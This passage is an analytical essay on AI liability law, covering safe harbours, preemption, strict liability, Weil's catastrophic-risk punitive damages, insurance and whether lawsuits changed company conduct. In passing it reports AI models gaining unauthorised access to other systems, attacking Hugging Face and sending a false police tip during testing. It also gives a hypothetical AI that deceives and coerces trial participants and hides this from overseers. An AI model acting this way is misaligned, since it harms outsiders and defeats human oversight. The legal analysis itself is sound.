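Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced a bill to create a safe harbour for developers of AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. It would protect developers from civil suits if they publish technical information about their models. According to NBC News, the protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or self-driving cars. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when a trained professional is using the tool.

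The argument has some merit when a radiologist can compare an AI system's reading with the scan itself. It is weaker when the system's error is hard to see, because the professional would then bear the cost of a flaw that only the developer could have found and fixed. A patient could also receive no compensation if the doctor had acted reasonably and the developer was immune.

Other safe harbours would protect companies that follow a recognised standard. MultiState reports that some states have proposed this for users of the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. Such a rule gives companies a reason to adopt the standard and a clearer idea of their legal duties. However, the NIST framework mostly describes how an organisation should identify and manage risks, not how safe a model must be, so a company could follow it diligently and still release a dangerous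 chatbot. The AI LEAD Act handles this better by letting a court consider compliance with safety rules without treating it as conclusive.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for better governance, and no-fault compensation, which pays victims without a lawsuit. The group recommends investigating how to combine them. A combination could answer the main objection to safe harbours, because a compensation fund could pay a patient who would otherwise get nothing from an immune developer.

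### Can Washington override the states?

Most American liability law is state law, and Congress can displace it, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state's laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that Trump's order does not protect companies from ordinary lawsuits. Congress has not passed a general preemption law for AI since then, so state negligence and product liability rules still apply.

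Two drafts from 2026 would change this to different degrees. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act in June. It would replace state rules with federal ones for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors wanted greater uniformity (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). In September, Trahan was still urging a House committee to take up the proposal (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026).

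Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft bill would give developers a duty of care and repeal Section 230 after two years. It is also meant to create a single federal rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that a clause preserving generally applicable state laws could leave many of them in force. The wording of such clauses matters to victims. If a federal law displaced only state rules written for AI, California could no longer bar defendants from blaming the AI, but families could still sue for negligence. Their cases could end if the law displaced every state rule affecting AI developers.

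The Trump administration's position makes broad preemption harder to justify. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new regulation. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the warning threatened unspecified consequences. It did not give victims a new right to sue.

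Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. The main federal hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. For now, a government that wants developers to fear lawsuits has to rely largely on state courts and state laws. If Congress displaced those laws without creating a federal right to sue, it would remove much of the liability that Bessent and Sacks are counting on.

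## Should AI developers pay even when nothing was defective?

Most of these statutes and bills make a developer pay for harm caused by a defect or by carelessness. An older rule requires neither. It grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. The modern American version is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

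The rule covers only harm from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. If a lorry's dynamite explodes, the victims do not have to prove carelessness, but a pedestrian run over by the same lorry does. The rule might cover an AI agent's attack on a hospital network, but probably not a chatbot's bad tax advice.

### How a frontier model fares on the legal tests

A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The Second Restatement lists six factors to weigh.

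| Factor | Training or running a frontier model |
|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Disputed; strongest for models that can hack or help to make weapons |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Favours strict liability, since one model can act in many places at once |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Favours strict liability, since nobody can yet make a highly capable model reliably safe |
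| The activity is not common | Few companies train such models, but a great many people use them |
| The activity does not suit its location | Matters little, because the harm can travel over the internet |
| The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community | Favours the developer, given AI's many uses |

The Third Restatement reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Value to the community is no longer a separate factor, which helps people harmed by AI. The common-usage condition helps developers, who could argue that AI is like electricity transmission. The Restatement's commentary treats transmission as common because whole communities rely on it, even though few companies do it.

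The outcome therefore depends largely on how a judge describes the activity. "Supplying AI" would probably fail the test. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil proposes the narrower category of training and deploying systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties, which is more likely to pass. The rule is also harder to apply to misuse. American courts have generally refused to apply it to gun makers, because the danger arises when somebody else uses the gun.

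Because of the condition about reasonable care, evidence that helps a victim prove negligence can weaken a claim for strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the shipping of a toxic chemical because careful maintenance of the tank car would have prevented the leak. OpenAI found that its models broke into systems far less often with ChatGPT's normal set-up. That finding would help Hugging Face prove negligence, but OpenAI could also use it to argue that ordinary care deals with the danger and strict liability is unnecessary.

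Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published in Tech Policy Press eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, takes the opposite view of the July attack. "Ultrahazardous" is an older name for the same doctrine. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, relies on developers' own reports that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that the guardrails will always be imperfect. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from studying the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the company using it could each be liable for the full harm.

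Porcaro admits that the argument is not certain to succeed, because the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. A court would therefore have to extend the rule to cover even the attack on Hugging Face. He also points out that a state legislature could extend it more easily.

### Care, and how much of the activity to do

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A motorist who drives carefully for 50,000 miles a year endangers more people than one who drives equally carefully for 5,000. Negligence law treats them alike because liability depends on how carefully they drove, not how much. Strict liability makes both motorists pay for the accidents they cause, so each has a reason to skip trips that are not worth the risk.

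Suppose a developer is deciding how many large experiments to run with autonomous agents. In this invented example, proper isolation and monitoring cost $1 million per experiment and reduce the expected harm to outsiders from $10 million to $4 million. The developer will take these precautions whether or not it must pay when nothing was defective, because they cost less than the liability they avoid.

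| Experiment | Benefit to developer | Cost of care | Expected harm despite care | Net benefit to everyone | Goes ahead under negligence? | Goes ahead under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12m | $1m | $4m | $7m | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $8m | $1m | $4m | $3m | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $4m | $1m | $4m | −$1m | Yes | No |
| Fourth | $2m | $1m | $4m | −$3m | Yes | No |

Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for the harm its precautions don't prevent, so it runs every experiment that earns more than $1 million. Under strict liability, each experiment costs it $5 million, so it stops after two. The total net benefit is $6 million under negligence and $10 million under strict liability.

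A court could in theory call the third experiment negligent, but it would need to know what every experiment was worth to the developer. Weil notes that under current law a victim cannot win by arguing that the company should not have built or deployed the system. Strict liability gives potential victims less reason to limit their own exposure. That matters for cyclists, who can choose a quieter road, but much less for strangers to an AI experiment, who do not know it is happening.

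In the table, the developer receives the whole benefit. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to other people. If each experiment also produced $2 million of knowledge that the developer could not charge for, the two rules would do equally well, at $14 million each. With larger benefits to outsiders, negligence would do better. Slabe makes a related point against strict criminal liability, which is that it usually applies to activities with a narrow purpose, such as transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI has many uses.

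Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, not by letting developers impose risks on strangers. In the example, a subsidy of $2 million per experiment would lead the developer to run exactly the three that are worthwhile. This is the better policy in theory, but a legislature might enact the liability without ever enacting the subsidy. The legislature would also have to estimate the benefits, which is about as hard as estimating the risks.

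Slabe's other objection, that a strict rule holds careful companies liable as well as careless ones, is weaker in civil law. In the example, a careful developer expects to pay $4 million per experiment and a careless one $10 million, so care still saves money. Unlike a conviction, an order to pay compensation also does not label the company a wrongdoer.

### When the developer cannot pay

All of this assumes that the developer can pay for whatever harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when it can't. Suppose the $4 million of expected harm is a one-in-1,000 chance of a $4 billion disaster, and the chance rises to one in 400 without care. The developer and its insurer can pay at most $500 million.

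Under strict liability, the developer now expects to pay $500,000 per experiment if it is careful and $1.25 million if it is not. Being careful would cost $1 million and save only $750,000 in liability, so the developer doesn't take care. It then runs all four experiments, at a net loss to society of $14 million.

Negligence works better in this case. A careful developer owes nothing, so taking care saves it the full $1.25 million and is worth the cost. The developer still runs too many experiments, but the result is a net benefit of $6 million. Supporters of strict liability often overlook this. Strict liability would make the developer stop after two experiments only if it had more than $3 billion to lose.

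The largest AI companies have far more than $500 million, but the disasters that worry people are also far larger than $4 billion. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, a figure US regulators use, such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful models if those models cause a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. The proposal would establish who was responsible, but these are the cases in which the responsible company is least likely to be able to pay.

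### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would instead charge developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far worse, a jury would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that was avoided.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion, which makes the expected cost $2 billion. Divided among the 100 people harmed, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

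Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one victim's punitive award. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it at the time of training or release. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

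The last fraction directs more of the money to the most revealing cases. Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants, while the other 50 received a wrong dose because of a clerical bug. If EP is 1 for the deceived group and 0.2 for the others, the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million, still $2 billion in total. A developer would therefore save little by fixing the clerical bugs but not the deception.

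The clinical trial example gives the right incentive only if the trial was certain to fail. If the chance of failure was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million in punitive damages for creating a risk valued at $2 billion. The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm expected in advance, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. Each award then rises to $200 million and the total to $20 billion. However, Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would make the expected payment too low again. Even with the correction, the less likely such a failure is, the larger the award has to be, and at some point it too would be more than the developer could pay.

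Weil acknowledges that the scheme works badly if developers do not expect such warnings. The scheme also depends on victims of near misses suing. Hugging Face chose not to, though the prospect of a very large award might have led it to sue.

Juries would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Random errors in juries' estimates would not matter much either, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. But experts disagree far more about catastrophic risk than about lost wages. If one witness puts the chance at 0.02 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the total in Weil's example could be $200 million or $20 billion.

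The legal obstacles are also serious. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuries to people outside the case. Weil expects that legislation would be needed, but a statute cannot remove a constitutional limit. A legislature might do better to create a separate charge for catastrophic risk, payable to the state.

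### Compulsory insurance and shared funds

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could deploy a model only if it could get affordable coverage or set aside enough money of its own. The insurer would be a more cautious decision-maker, which is useful if the developer's executives are overconfident.

In the earlier example, a $4 billion policy would cost at least $4 million per experiment with care and $10 million without it. The developer would take care and stop after two experiments, just as it would if it could pay for the disaster itself. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the developer is taking care. Otherwise it must charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves $1 million by being careless. Compulsory insurance therefore requires inspections. It also requires insurers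 willing to sell it, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers becoming less willing.

The American nuclear industry has a fund for losses too large for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each reactor operator buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes up to a set limit. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what further help victims should get. For serious accidents, the operators give up most of their defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

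Weil rejects this model for AI because the cap leaves the public bearing the worst losses. He thinks it makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters. He also argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. He is right about the cap, but the shared layer could exist without one.

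One such proposal, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers share the bill if one of them caused more damage than it could pay for. Each company's share of the excess would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits sets its charges. Those two inputs measure a company's size better than its care, so a careful developer might pay as much as a reckless rival. Still, companies that might have to pay for their rivals' disasters have a strong reason to demand good safety standards from them. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents.

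A shared fund would raise the limit on what victims can collect but not remove it. Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable increases the largest harm that can be compensated by less than a factor of ten.

### Which rule rewards ignorance?

Developers' fear that test records will help a victim's lawyer is greatest under negligence, because the victim has to prove carelessness. Strict liability seems to remove that fear, because the developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger.

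Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm but cost $30 million to fix. Under strict liability, finding and fixing the flaw saves the developer $70 million, so running the test saves $7 million on average, or $5 million after subtracting the price of the test. Under negligence, suppose that no court would expect a company to run such a new kind of test. A developer that skips it then owes nothing for the harm. A developer that runs it spends $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of needing the $30 million repair, since leaving a known flaw unfixed would be negligent, so it ends up $5 million worse off on average.

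The result changes if a court treats the failure to test as careless, which it can do under negligence law once the test is standard in the industry. But negligence law gives developers little reason to invent the test. Weil argues the same about safety research generally, because reasonable care requires only established precautions, whereas strict liability rewards a developer for finding new ones.

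Even under strict liability, a developer can have reasons to avoid learning about its system's dangers. Ordinary punitive damages depend on what the company knew, and a record that it knew of a danger can also draw the attention of prosecutors and regulators. Weil's own proposal restores part of this incentive because N depends on the information the developer had or should have had, so a troubling test result could increase the punitive damages it owes.

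Strict liability gives developers a better reason to investigate flaws than to disclose them, because they can fix a flaw privately, whereas a public report helps victims prove that the model caused their injuries. Ramakrishnan concludes that any kind of liability must be combined with regulators or neutral experts who can ensure that companies investigate properly. Weil treats regulation as a supplement to liability, but Ramakrishnan has the better argument on disclosure.

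### Open models and the tradition of fault

Compulsory insurance would be hardest on developers that let anyone download their models. Insurers would struggle to price the risk of a model that nobody can recall and might refuse to cover it, which could make the requirement an effective ban on open release. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to a related complaint by Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers.

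Requiring insurance only for models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small developers, since few of them release models that could help someone build a weapon. For the rest, a ban may be justified if the model is too dangerous to insure. But an insurer may also refuse because it has no claims history, and such a refusal is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A government that requires insurance should therefore be ready to provide it when private companies will not.

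Insurance would not cover every harm that open release can cause. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. But if the release helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a harmful product, no court would make Meta pay. He accepts that open release may need direct regulation.

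A final objection is that courts have mostly moved towards requiring fault. They rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, and even strict product liability now often depends on whether the maker took reasonable care. *Law Proofing the Future* argues for applying general legal principles to AI, on the grounds that rules written early for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies. Negligence can also be easier to prove than supporters of strict liability suggest. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

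Those points are good reasons for judges to be cautious about extending the doctrine, but a legislature could still extend it. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, was still calling for changes to the law in October. A legislature could also make the rule temporary. The first Restatement of Torts, in the 1930s, classed flying as ultrahazardous, and most American courts later switched to negligence as aircraft became safer and more common. Strict liability for frontier AI could end the same way once developers can show that ordinary care is enough to control their models.

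## Have lawsuits and insurers changed how AI companies behave?

Supporters of liability, whether or not it requires fault, assume that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm. AI companies have changed several products soon after families or governments sued them. But the companies also faced bad publicity, official inquiries and new laws around the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused the changes.

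### Restrictions on teenagers

| Change | Closest earlier suit | Gap | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors, October 2024 | Garcia's | Same day | News coverage of her son's death |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT, 29 September 2025 | The Raines', 26 August | 34 days | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 11 September |
| Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chats for minors, 29 October 2025 | More families', September | About six weeks | The same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
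| OpenAI widens its alerts to parents, 13 July 2026 | Florida's, June | Two to six weeks | Inquiry by 42 state attorneys general |

Character.AI made its first change on the day Megan Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company could not have designed and tested the feature in a few hours, so the filing itself cannot have prompted the work. It may have planned the change anyway. It may also have expected a suit, since Garcia's son Sewell had died eight months earlier, and in that case the threat of liability prompted the change before any suit was filed.

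Five weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also announced tools that let parents link their account to a teenager's, adjust its settings and receive safety notifications. OpenAI had promised these controls on the day of the suit, more than two weeks before the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into chatbots and children, so the inquiry cannot explain the decision. A better explanation is that the controls were already in development, as OpenAI said in early September, since five weeks is a short time to build them from nothing. The suit probably brought the launch forward, but it may have had no other effect on the controls.

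Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats went much further. It came five months after Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed, and soon after other families had sued. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes one of those cases, brought by the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In a statement quoted by Boyle, a writer for Movieguide, the company instead cited "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators. A company being sued has a strong reason not to credit the plaintiffs, so this statement is weak evidence either way. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) credits both lawmakers and lawsuits.

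Existing and proposed laws do not fully explain the ban. California's companion chatbot law, signed two weeks earlier, required safeguards for minors but did not exclude them. A Senate bill that would have excluded them appeared only the day before the announcement. The ban also cost Character.AI fairly little. Its chief executive said that it had about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10 per cent gave their age as under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. OpenAI, which faced a similar suit over a similar death, kept its teenage users.

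Publicity and regulation are not wholly separate from the lawsuits as explanations, because many of the news reports were about the lawsuits, and the families' complaints made the chat logs public. If companies responded to that publicity, this supports the claim that suing changes what they do, but not the claim that the prospect of paying damages does, since a newspaper investigation might have had the same effect.

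The July 2026 change is the hardest to attribute. That month, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. Vandana Joshi had sued two months earlier over the shooting at Florida State University, but the suspect was 20, so the alert would not have covered him. The alert fits better with the attorneys general's investigation, which covered user safety and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

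A company might hesitate to fix a product during a lawsuit because the fix could look like an admission that the old version was defective. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence reduces that concern by generally barring victims from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. Courts may still admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies it.

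### Has anyone measured the effect on harm?

No published study appears to show whether any of these changes reduced injuries or deaths. The closest evidence is OpenAI's report in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive mental health conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. That is a large improvement if it holds in ordinary use, but OpenAI was grading its own model and did not measure what happened to users after they read the replies.

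Death statistics would not show whether the ban saved lives. Suppose that 2 million minors used Character.AI and that seven in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. About 140 of them would die by suicide in a typical year, mostly for reasons unrelated to the app. Chance alone would often move that total by ten or more, so nobody could tell from the figures if the ban saved five lives a year.

A researcher could learn more by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the ban, using a more common outcome such as hospital visits for self-harm. The study would also have to follow teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes that the announcement immediately raised questions about how the company would verify ages. Similarly, the parental controls protect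 only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

### Contracts, terms of use and lobbying

AI developers limited their liability by contract well before the chatbot suits. OpenAI's consumer terms capped what it would owe a user at $100 or the user's last twelve months of fees, whichever was greater, and required business customers to cover some claims against it. These terms matter in court because OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its rules, but they are not a response to his parents' suit. When several news outlets reported in early November 2025 that OpenAI had banned tailored medical and legal advice without a professional's involvement, OpenAI replied that the rule was not new.

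Some contracts shift liability from customers to AI developers. In late 2023, while authors and artists were suing AI companies over training data, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims. Microsoft had made a similar promise in September, so competition for worried customers probably explains much of this. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale discloses indemnities with no cap, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's complaint that developers push costs onto business customers is therefore only partly right. Large customers can bargain for protection, unlike people who just click "accept". These contracts also do not bind third parties such as Hugging Face.

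Lobbying over liability also began before the first lawsuit over a chatbot death. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic had asked legislators to rely less on rules enforced in advance and more on liability after a catastrophe. In April 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for mass casualties if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. This lobbying suggests that companies think liability could be expensive, but winning immunity would reduce their legal risk without making their products safer.

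### What insurers have done

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays if, for example, a customer slips on a wet floor. Insurers can now exclude AI from these policies using standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three exclusions for generative AI. If a hardware shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, the insurer would not have to pay for the customer's injuries under the broadest exclusion. Under a narrower one, the policy would still cover the injuries, but not a false accusation that the chatbot made against a rival shop. The third applies to injury and damage from products a company has sold or work it has finished, so it might apply to a toy with a chatbot inside.

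By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use this wording, but a lawyer told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely they would apply it. In September, most policies still did not mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers to argue about coverage after an accident (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked their policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

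An insurance exclusion cannot make a company more careful if the company does not know about it. Erin Kenneally, whose firm sells risk evidence to insurers, says that many businesses have lost cover for AI without buying a policy to replace it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her firm gains if insurers take the problem seriously, but John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has also warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

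Insurers are cautious partly because of lawsuits. EconoFact points out that they also lack the reliable data on AI incidents they need to predict losses. An insurer can price a teenager's car policy using data from millions of earlier crashes, but it has no comparable record for AI agents.

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. It might not cover a chatbot that was dangerous from the start, which is what plaintiffs usually claim in design-defect cases. Sellers of such policies rarely publish their prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether careful companies pay less.

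The largest developers need far more insurance than they can buy. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell well short of OpenAI's possible losses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' money instead, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. That settlement concerned copyright, not a defective product, but it shows that a single case can exceed the limit of an insurance policy.

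### What companies tell investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic also warns that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

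The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also discloses that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The disclosures are useful, but the section's length is poor evidence that Anthropic behaves differently, because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything. Sellers also reports that insurance for Anthropic's directors and officers is becoming more expensive. Insurers may fear lawsuits over AI, but any company's premiums tend to rise when it sells shares to the public.

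### Evidence from older products

The sequence of events is clearer in an earlier software dispute, over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Crash victims alleged that it encouraged reckless driving. O'Neill and Damsky describe one such case, in which Georgia's highest court later allowed a claim for negligent design. Snap, the app's maker, kept the filter for about five years after the first suits. In May 2021, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a similar claim, and Snap removed the filter about six weeks later. The company said that hardly anyone used it. If so, the filter would have been easy to give up, but the timing suggests that losing immunity mattered more than being sued.

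The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that such effects are common. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argue that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to be careful, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set safety standards, so lawsuits add little safety at a high cost. They estimate that for each dollar a victim receives, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative expenses. The studies they found, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, did not show that greater liability had reduced accidents.

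The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that evidence on three products cannot support so general a conclusion, that markets and regulators miss many dangers, and that people injured by a wrongdoer are entitled to redress whether or not it deters anyone. The first two points are especially strong for chatbots. In 2025, no regulator certified ChatGPT the way aviation regulators certify new aircraft, and parents could not avoid a danger they had not heard of. But OpenAI and Character.AI responded to bad publicity about as quickly as Polinsky and Shavell would predict for a popular product.

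A 1994 federal law protected makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), one of the better empirical studies, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft before and after that age. They estimated that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 per cent. Owners who could no longer count on compensation seem to have become more careful, for example by flying less at night and filing more flight plans.

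The result provides little evidence about whether liability leads to better designs, because the makers had designed those aircraft at least 18 years earlier. It also applies poorly to teenage suicides, because the prospect of a lawsuit by his parents does not lead a suicidal teenager to take more risks. It could well apply to companies that deploy AI systems. A bank that expects the developer to pay for a faulty assistant has less reason to test it before letting customers use it.

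Liability can also affect how much companies invest in new designs. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They found that liability raised research and development spending, relative to sales, by 15 per cent at the average level of liability costs in their sample, but reduced it at very high levels. They did not measure accidents, and a company can spend more on research without making its products safer. Still, the finding counts against the claim that any increase in liability must slow innovation.

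## When can an executive be prosecuted under existing law?

Under existing law, prosecutors would struggle to convict an executive for something an AI system did by itself. Most crimes require a guilty mind, and the main American statutes that allow executives to be convicted without one cover matters such as food and medicines.

### Crimes an executive commits, orders or helps

An executive who tells an engineer to break into a rival's servers, or deliberately helps, is as guilty as the engineer. An executive is not guilty merely for being in charge, even though *respondeat superior* can make the company guilty of the engineer's crime.

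According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, aiding and abetting a crime generally requires a deliberate act intended to make the crime succeed, and knowing that a customer might misuse a service is not enough. The guide contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty, and three more were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

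The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is more like FedEx than Backpage, since it offers criminals the same product as everybody else. A developer that tuned a model to write ransomware and advertised it to extortionists would be closer to Backpage.

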